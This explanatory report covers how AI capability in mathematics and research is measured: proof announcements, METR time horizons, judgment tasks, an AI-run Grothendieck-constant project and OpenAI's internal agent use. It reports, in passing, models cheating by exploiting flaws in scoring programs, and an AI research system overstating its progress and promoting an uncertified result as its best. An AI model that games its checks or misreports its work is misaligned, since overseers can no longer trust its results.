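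The unit distance proof had an easier reception. OpenAI's write-up was 18 pages long, and Alon and colleagues had a shorter version ready when the company announced the proof. A later paper made every step explicit and sharper and was still about as long as the original, according to Computational Complexity. Other AI proofs are harder for experts to absorb. In August, Alpöge and Claude produced a paper of nearly 100 pages about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, which Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers of First Proof, described to Quanta Magazine as very poorly written.

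A proof that nobody has yet understood is also poor evidence about the system that produced it, because nobody can tell how much of the argument is new and how much is a skilful combination of known theory.

### Five things that announcements leave out

Tao complained in August that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics lacked scientific controls. He named four shortcomings, and Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth when they introduced FrontierMath Erdős.

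Tao lists reporting bias first, because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a rare exception, and Anthropic described it when announcing what the attempt had produced by accident. If the 650 ideas had produced nothing, outsiders might never have heard of them, and the November proof would look like a success on the first try.

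Tao also complains that companies often don't disclose how much computing they used or how many attempts they made. Epoch AI observes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have revealed little about the experiments behind them. Without these numbers, readers can't distinguish a proof that one agent found in three hours from one that took thousands of agents a month, and only the first would suggest that many more will follow.

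Human guidance is also hard for outsiders to assess. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the users are probably mathematically sophisticated and seldom publish their prompts, so their insight may have guided the search to an unknown degree. Alpöge is unusually frank about this guidance, but the note is still one participant's recollection.

Tao also worries about overlap with the existing literature, which led to a mistaken announcement in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. The literature search was useful, since the papers were obscure enough for Bloom to have missed them, but GPT-5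 had not solved the problems itself.

Few cases are so clear-cut. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a known proof to combining known techniques in a new way, as much good human research does. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods. The unit distance proof, which he considers a watershed, relies crucially on ideas that Alon and colleagues trace, at least in retrospect, to several earlier groups of number theorists. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's October proofs, on unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". A solution to an open problem may therefore not contain a new idea, though this kind of overlap with earlier work doesn't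 count against a system.

The fifth shortcoming is that nobody runs different models on the same problems. An announcement credits one model, often an internal one, so readers can't tell whether a rival model or last year's version could have done as well. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a partial exception, but only because two companies happened to publish on it.

A test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget removes all of these shortcomings except overlap with the literature. Using open problems reduces that overlap but does not eliminate it.

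### When one proof is enough

One reply is that some achievements are so hard that a single one is informative, whatever the success rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes this case for the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that for three decades people had named it, in advance, as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. After the earlier successes, by contrast, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

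Solving a famous problem is stronger evidence of a system's capability if the problem was named beforehand. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving any given famous problem, and that the chances are independent. If its developers try 4,000 problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%, so a success would be almost no evidence of how capable the system is. If they name one problem in advance, the chance is 0.1%, and a success is strong evidence that the system is much better than assumed. The Millennium Prize Problems are a list that nobody could have adjusted to suit AI. Six were open at the start of 2026. A system with the same small chance on each would have only a 0.6% chance of solving at least one, and AI systems helped to solve two within three months.

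Forecasters had not expected it either. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was for about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. Still, anyone whose forecast for AI in mathematics depended on the Riemann hypothesis remaining open for another decade has to change it, even without knowing a success rate.

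A single proof is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something. The refutation is strongest when people chose the target in advance, the proof can be checked reliably, and luck is not a plausible explanation. Famous problems meet all three conditions. A lucky guess can earn a point on FrontierMath, but it won't produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The announced solution is not enough to show how often, how cheaply or how independently AI can do such work. A company deciding whether to spend a million dollars on the next conjecture needs to know about the failed attempts and what they cost. Yudkowsky also claims that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, but this is a prediction about other tasks and needs evidence from them. The failed attempt in August is the closest evidence of what Claude can do on this problem without a number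 theorist choosing the direction.

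## Time horizons: measuring tasks by how long they take people

Even the best mathematical evidence doesn't show how well AI systems do other kinds of work. For software and AI research, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a graph of these horizons against the models' release dates then spread widely, often with the suggestion that AI would soon replace many office workers.

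A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it may need only a few minutes for each. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI system can work on its own.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A four-minute task might be looking up a fact, while longer ones include writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the eight-hour example of making a Python program run faster by using a graphics processor. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

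METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets from these tasks to a horizon:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.
2. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate of the time instead.
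3. The model attempts each task six times, with the same instructions and generally the same tools as the people had. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, its formula is:

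log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of success, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A larger α means a more capable model, and a larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the α and β that best fit the model's recorded successes and failures. When *p* is one half, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the right-hand side is also 0 and *t*, the horizon, is 2^(α/β).

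Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In February 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The longer horizon is 13.8 times the shorter one, or 3.79 doublings, so β is 1.386 divided by 3.79, or 0.366.

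A four-hour task is 1.86 doublings below 14.5 hours. Multiplying 1.86 by 0.366 gives log-odds of 0.68, which corresponds to a 66% chance of success. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 63 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 37% |
| 160 hours (about a working month) | 22% |
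| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 7% |

The curve is fairly flat: making a task ten times as long lowers the predicted success rate only from 66% to 37%, so the model should still complete some tasks well beyond its horizon. However, the last three rows are extrapolations, because METR's longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours. The curve is no more trustworthy for very short tasks, where it implies that the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people about nine seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

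A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in the original estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same tendency across 26 models. A model's runs on the same task all agree 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if only task length mattered. Repeated attempts therefore help less than the success rate alone would suggest, as with GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems.

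After METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon at about 12 hours instead of 14.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the specific number literally. At the latest estimated rate of progress, a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

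### Three versions of the scale

In 2025 METR used 170 tasks and found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models soon succeeded on so many of the tasks that METR needed longer ones. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

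The new tasks tended to raise the estimates for recent models and lower those for older ones, which made progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR says that the new estimates mostly stayed within its earlier confidence intervals and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

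By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged task set nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

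The table converts each estimate of the doubling time into growth per year.

| Version and models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First version, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| First version, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 version, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 version, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
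| November 2026 version | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The starting date matters as much as the choice of tasks. With the January version, horizons grow sevenfold a year if the trend begins in 2023 and seventeenfold if it begins in 2024. Horizons still more than triple each year in every row, so the disagreement is about the speed of growth.

Changing the tasks also makes forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that was much too low. The 27-hour horizon reported in November was measured on harder tasks, on which the same model would probably have a shorter horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the original forecast.

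### How accurate the human times are

METR's curve treats the time for each task as exactly known. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the January version are experts' estimates rather than measurements. The share is much higher among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The measured times have biases too. METR averages only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records its length as three hours, though a typical person would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR also let people use AI help on one group of machine-learning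 tasks, which shortened their times.

The recorded times are too long because METR's testers have never seen the task before. An employee who knows a program may fix in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer three hours. Critics object that the horizons therefore exaggerate how much of an employee's work a model can do. METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do what someone who knows the project does in a day. METR chose self-contained tasks because they are fair to both people and models, since neither has any background on the project.

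These errors affect the level of the horizons much more than the trend. If every recorded human time is twice the true one, every horizon doubles too, but the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

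An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but put 20-hour tasks at 40 hours. Only the newest models would then get horizons that are too long, and the trend would be too steep. ErnestScribbler suggests that the measured times may have a similar bias. If METR gave harder tasks to better testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

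*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how far off estimated times can be. WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, and its creator asked four AI models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on each. Their answers for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three tasks before seeing the models' answers, and the models' estimates were three to eight times as long as his own. Based on the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's revised figure. Horizons doubled every 4.8 months, or every 5.7 months after an adjustment to match the creator's estimates. The estimates were therefore far too uncertain to establish how long the horizons were, but they barely affected the growth rate.

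### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

On METR's graph, a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether both rises make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which models could do it, then compared difficulty with human time without assuming a straight-line relation.

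Task difficulty increased fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly increased. A model that can do the three-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones too, so raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 to 300. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, especially for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

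Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so a graph can't show whether progress is exponential. This is a good reason not to read "tenfold a year" as a tenfold gain in ability, but a weaker objection to using horizons to compare models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human time, and their results, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons.

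Longer tasks could bring another flat stretch, or a steep one. If a month-long software project consists mostly of week-long pieces that a model can already do and combine, a small improvement might raise its horizon from a week to a month. If month-long projects instead depend on early decisions whose mistakes appear only weeks later, the horizon could stall even as the model improves at all shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight line found so far continues beyond 30 hours.

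### Horizons in mathematics and other fields

METR's 2025 comparison across fields found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for contest mathematics, scientific questions and software, and much shorter ones for work that requires looking at a screen. Horizons grew exponentially in most fields, though at different rates. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured on software does not represent AI in general.

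Testers can no longer use contest mathematics to measure a model's time horizon. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, they need problems that it solves and longer ones that it fails. Models now solve every problem of an Olympiad, each of which takes a top contestant about 100 minutes, so the results show only that their horizons are longer than that.

In some fields, human time hardly predicts what AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR tried the method on questions about videos and found such a low correlation between human time and success that it doubted whether a horizon made sense. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found the same weak correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One can always fit a logistic curve to such data, but the point where it crosses 50% means little if a model does about as well on long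 tasks as on short ones.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the method to answering questions without first writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 and similar models had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The same model can therefore have a horizon of minutes or hours, depending on the tasks and whether it can write down intermediate steps.

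### Why open problems have no human time

To measure how long a task takes people, METR needs at least one person who has finished it, or an expert who can judge how long finishing it would take. Open problems are unsolved, so they have no completion times to average.

A problem's age does not measure how long people worked on it. The Erdős–Sós conjecture dates from 1962, and 64 years would put it far beyond any task on METR's scale, but people did not work on it continuously, and nobody recorded the hours they spent. METR's definition of a long task also excludes adding up separate efforts, so decades of unconnected attempts at a conjecture do not count as one. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where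 each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Even a complete record of failed attempts would give only a lower limit on the time a proof takes. Suppose mathematicians had spent 30,000 hours on a conjecture without success, and each hour had the same small chance of producing a proof. With 95% confidence, the average time to a proof would then be at least about 10,000 hours. In reality, the chance changes whenever somebody publishes a useful idea. Alpöge and Claude finished their Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks of OpenAI's announcement of a related result, and the same project might have failed a year earlier. The time needed depends on what mathematicians already know, so it is not a fixed property of the problem.

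Experts can estimate how long an open problem would take people to solve. Contributors did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and their estimates ranged from one week to ten years. METR also relies on estimates, but its experts know that the task can be done. For an open problem, a mathematician has to guess which approach will work, and whether any will. The WeirdML estimates differed by a factor of ten even though the estimators had example solutions for many of the score levels. At the current rate, a tenfold error corresponds to about a year of AI progress. First Proof showed that even actual research times can be poor predictors of what AI systems will solve.

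Once someone has solved the problem, testers could time how long an expert takes to write up the proof. That time would be easy to measure but would leave out the search for the idea. The argument for the Erdős–Sós conjecture is so short that a specialist who knew it could probably write it down within a day. On METR's scale, that would make it a task of a few hours, and leading models usually complete tasks of that length. Yet GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts, and the other four models in the official test all failed.

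The model's own working time is no better as a measure. Astra's successful run on that problem took 20 hours, but faster chips or more copies of the model working in parallel would change that figure without making the problem any easier. METR does not report how long AI systems take on its tasks because the time varies greatly with the company that runs the model. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so 20 hours of a model's time does not equal 20 hours of a mathematician's. Using machine time would also make a problem look easier each time a faster model solved it, and the length of a failed run shows only when the budget ran out.

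Testers could also work backwards from a model's success rate on a set of open problems to the task length at which its curve predicts that rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, a rate of 3% would correspond to about five years of full-time work. But this assumes that open problems lie on the same curve as software tasks. The horizon is also useful only because human time predicts success on tasks the model has not tried, and a length calculated from the model's failures cannot explain those failures.

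### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Time horizons are also limited as a measure of AI research, because METR's main tasks have clear instructions and a program that can score the result, whereas much research has neither. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that selecting such tasks makes the horizons badly misleading about real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own employees' research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's.

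METR accepts much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as "much 'cleaner'" than most paid work, and Kwa and colleagues already found in 2025 that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Its November update therefore includes more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment.

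Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap, though. Naam had no measured METR horizons for the latest models and calculated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the best models in September 2026, this gave 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. But METR's own November measurements reached at most 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If the two differed by the same factor as for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about two hours and the gap roughly tenfold. That is still large, and it could come from vaguer instructions, from comparing AI with employees who already know the project, or from METR's choice of tasks that a program can score.

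## Tasks without a clear goal or a quick check

A model's time horizon seems to depend heavily on how precisely its tasks are specified. In March 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on certain software tasks with extremely precise specifications. METR's tasks are specified less precisely. If the guess is right, a model's horizon can differ by a factor of eight or more between two kinds of software task, and the precision of the specifications probably explains much of the difference.

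### Code that passes its tests and still isn't acceptable

Tasks can also be vague about what counts as success. Software is a good place to study this because evaluators can score the same work in two ways. A program can run the project's tests, which METR calls algorithmic scoring, or an experienced developer can read the whole change and decide whether the project should accept it, which METR calls holistic scoring.

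METR compared automatic tests with human review in August 2025, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Reviewers looked at one randomly chosen run per task and asked whether the project could accept the agent's code without substantial extra work. METR found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was. METR's *Research Update* (2025) lists the five kinds of fault reviewers looked for: missing or incorrect core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. The automatic tests mainly catch the first kind.

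With a sample of only 18, an agent whose work deserved acceptance half the time could easily have scored anywhere from 5 to 13.

METR repeated the comparison in March 2026 with newer agents and SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from open-source projects. According to METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests for 80% of tasks would produce acceptable work for about 40%.

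A loss of that size greatly affects a time horizon. METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work, the chance would fall to 33%, which the same curve predicts only for tasks of about 55 hours. The model would have no 50% horizon, because it would have to pass every test to get half of its work accepted.

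The comparison puts agents at a disadvantage because, as METR (2026) points out, they get one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after reading reviewers' comments. METR also thinks that better prompting could remove many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. If so, part of the gap comes from the instructions. Every project has standards that nobody has fully written down, and newcomers learn them from reviewers. An agent that meets these standards once somebody spells them out can write the code well enough, but it cannot yet work out what the maintainers want.

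### METR's judgment tasks

For its November 2026 update, METR added judgment tasks. Experts have to assess the results because there is no quick automatic check like the tests that can be run on code. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

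Press accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that none was good enough for METR to use. This is a weaker claim, because a design can contain useful ideas and still be unfit to run. Both accounts quote METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

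The labels are a better guide than the paraphrases. They place the model close to METR's minimum standard, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the model's designs were useless. Still, a design that barely meets the standard may not be worth the weeks of staff time needed to build it.

Few judgment tasks exist so far, and most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". If METR had rated ten designs from a model and found none useful, the model's true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

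The raters may also disagree with one another, as experts did about whether one of Aletheia's First Proof solutions was complete. Mathematicians share stricter standards for proofs than anyone has for evaluation designs, so METR's raters had more room to differ. They also judged the designs for METR's purposes, and a company testing its customer-service software might have chosen different ones. Mixing in anonymous designs by METR's own researchers would help put the ratings in context. If colleagues accepted only one in five of those, a model's failures would look much less serious.

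A single rating also mixes taste with correctness. A design might fall below the bar because its scoring method is broken, which is an error, or because METR's staff find what it measures uninteresting, which is partly a matter of preference. Error and preference are even harder to separate when rating philosophical arguments. A model that disagrees with the human ratings used as the standard may have overlooked a flaw, or it may give more weight to a consideration on which philosophers disagree. The 2025 code review avoided some of this problem by recording five kinds of fault separately.

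### Finding the right statement

The University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt has argued that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows what finding one involves. It describes a project from the summer of 2026 that used AI to study the Grothendieck constant, a number whose exact value has been unknown since 1953.

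The Grothendieck constant measures how well an easy problem approximates a hard one. The hard problem starts with a table of numbers in which every row and every column gets a label of +1 or −1. Each entry is multiplied by the labels of its row and column, and the results are added up. The goal is to find the labels that give the largest total, which is very hard for big tables. Computers can efficiently solve a relaxed version in which each label is an arrow of length one, in a space with any number of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows replaces the product of two labels. The largest relaxed total is never smaller than the largest original total, and the constant is the largest possible ratio of the first to the second.

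When the project began, mathematicians knew that the constant was at least 1.6769. They had always raised this lower bound by constructing a table with a large ratio. The AI system raised it to 6π/11, or about 1.7136, without constructing a table. It studied Krivine schemes, which are methods for turning the arrows back into labels. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had proved that the best mixtures of these schemes come arbitrarily close to the constant. A proof that no such scheme can perform better than some limit therefore also proves that the constant is at least the corresponding value.

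The difficulty was to find a limit that applied to mixtures as well as to single schemes. Each scheme has a function that describes its performance, and the first two coefficients of that function are *b*₁ and *b*₃. The system's earlier attempts used quantities that do not average when schemes are mixed. It then proposed a family of conditions that do:

*b*₃ ≥ (1 + λ)*b*₁ − (λ + 5/6), for a chosen λ of at least 1/2

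If two schemes satisfy this inequality, every mixture of them does too, because one can average both sides. A proof for a given λ shows that the constant is at least π(1 + λ)/(2λ + 5/3), so choosing λ means choosing which theorem to attempt. With λ = 1/2 the bound would be about 1.767, but that case depends on an inequality that is still open. With λ = 1 the bound is 6π/11, and the proof reduces to one-dimensional inequalities that a computer can certify.

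The system found the family of statements by itself, which is evidence that AI can do this part of research. It was less sensible in choosing which case to work on, tending toward the strongest one it might be able to prove. Li and colleagues had to tell it to finish one case completely before trying to improve the result.

### When to persist and when to change course

In the system, a reasoning model, at first GPT-5.5 Pro and later GPT-5.6 Sol, chose what to work on and developed the arguments, and a coding agent, Claude Code, ran the computations. Written reports carried information from one session to the next, and the researchers left instructions in a file that the agents read from time to time. Between 16 June and 24 July 2026, the system ran about 240 sessions and made 2,091 calls to the reasoning model. The calls cost an estimated $5,400. The researchers gave about 40 instructions.

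One of the most important interventions came in session 18. In sessions 12 to 17, the system had tried six approaches to lowering the upper bound. All of them failed for the same reason, and it began a seventh. The researchers told it to try to prove that the obstacle was unavoidable, which led to the work on the lower bound. They added no new mathematics. The original description of the problem had already suggested the idea, and the system had collected the evidence without making the connection.

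The system got stuck again soon afterwards. It had proved a limit for schemes in two dimensions, and it spent 14 of the sessions from 32 to 51 trying to extend the result to all dimensions. In each of these sessions it solved a smaller problem in a restricted case and recorded this as progress, while the general problem stayed open. The researchers then asked for several sessions of theory without further programming. The family of inequalities came in session 56.

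Li and colleagues conclude that the system was very good at carrying out a step once somebody had chosen it, but much less reliable at choosing the next one. It could usually reconsider its approach when told to, but it lacked a sense of when to do so.

This diagnosis suggests an easy experiment in which a program reminds the system every ten sessions to look for a common cause behind its failures. If the reminders worked as well as the researchers' instructions, this kind of judgment would be easy to supply. If they made the system abandon good approaches too early, the value of the researchers' instructions would lie in their timing. The project can't settle the question, because Li and colleagues ran it once, without a comparison, and the same people designed, directed and assessed the system.

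The system also had trouble keeping an accurate record. In session 4 it wrote a fast program for estimating upper bounds, with a warning that the scores were safe only for exploration. Later summaries left out the warning, and in session 44 an uncertified score became the project's best result. The summaries also omitted a criterion the system had proved in session 8, which would have exposed the mistake. The system withdrew the result 25 days later, after proving the criterion again from scratch.

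The full archive contained both facts all along, but the system made its decisions from a short summary that it rewrote about 200 times. Even if each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping a given warning, only about 13% of warnings would survive all 200.

Other developers have tried to address this weakness. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that keeps a version history of its claims and a lasting record of failed approaches. Such a record is necessary but may not be enough, since the Grothendieck project also had one. The system also has to consult the right entry when it is relevant.

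### Questions that AI systems pose

Evidence about whether AI can pose good research questions comes mainly from people's experience working with it. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a February case study, reports that the systems could not reliably generate research questions and often continued along unproductive paths when stuck. Li and colleagues observed the same habit months later with newer models, so it is less likely to be due to one model or subject.

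AI advice about which questions to avoid can also be wrong. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of an undergraduate research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, mentions students who succeeded in directions that AI systems had called unpromising. These cases justify caution about the advice, but they don't give an error rate. Calculating one would also require counting the times the AI was right, including about directions that students never tried because of its advice.

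*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and places the recognition of important questions at the core of research, as something deeply human. Testers could examine part of that claim by asking AI systems and mathematicians to write questions in the same field, removing the names, and having other mathematicians choose the ones they would most like to see answered. This would measure whether a question looks interesting now, but it may take a decade to discover whether the question is fruitful, and by then the model that wrote it would be long obsolete.

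### Why checkable rewards favour some skills

The usual explanation for the lag in judgment concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to high scores. For programming, the score can come from running tests. For mathematics, it can come from comparing a final answer with a known one or from checking a proof in Lean. Computers can produce huge numbers of these scores.

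A decision to abandon one research direction for another may take months to prove right or wrong. It then yields a single score, which also depends on everything the team did afterwards. People or AI judges could rate the decision sooner, but people are slow and expensive, and several AI judges have scored even university-level proofs too high.

Li and colleagues suggest that training texts add to the problem because, as Liu also noted, published papers leave out most failed attempts. They suspect that this also explains the lost warnings, since a model that rewrites its notes in the style of a finished paper will tend to keep the result and leave out the doubts. They did not test this hypothesis.

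Some evidence from other benchmarks fits the explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and answers are easy to check. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. WeirdML also scores its tasks automatically, so this result suggests that progress depends on what companies choose to train for as well as on how easily answers can be checked.

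Progress on judgment tasks is harder to explain this way. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and the models' evaluation designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in only a year. If models learned only the skills that automatic scores reward, those designs should have stayed poor.

Training on checkable tasks may also improve judgment. A model that has debugged thousands of programs may have learned something general about which explanations to try first. In that case, judgment should keep improving along with programming and mathematics, though perhaps more slowly. Alternatively, companies may have become better at training models on experts' ratings, in which case progress would depend on how many good ratings they can collect. METR's two labels, a year apart, are compatible with both explanations. Testing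 more models would help distinguish between the two only if METR also knew how the companies had trained each model.

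## What is observed inside AI companies

Contests, open problems and time horizons all stand in for something that AI companies can observe directly, which is how much of their own research AI already does. In 2026 OpenAI published two studies of this, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. The figures concern four different quantities:

- Activity is how much work AI systems do, counted in hours, tokens, lines of code or experiments.
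- Task success is the share of delegated tasks that the systems complete.
- Speed of progress is how fast the company's models improve.
- Autonomy is how much of the research goes ahead without people deciding what to do.

Activity, speed and autonomy can each rise without the others. Agents that run all night on a bad idea increase only activity. A company can also speed up because agents write its routine code, even if people still choose every experiment.

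### Activity at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

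Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing capacity had grown too, so the agents may explain only part of the rise. August also shows why a count of experiments is a poor measure of progress. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra-class models had lost.

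A fall in requests for help is better evidence that the agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers had been unhelpful.

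### How often delegated work succeeds

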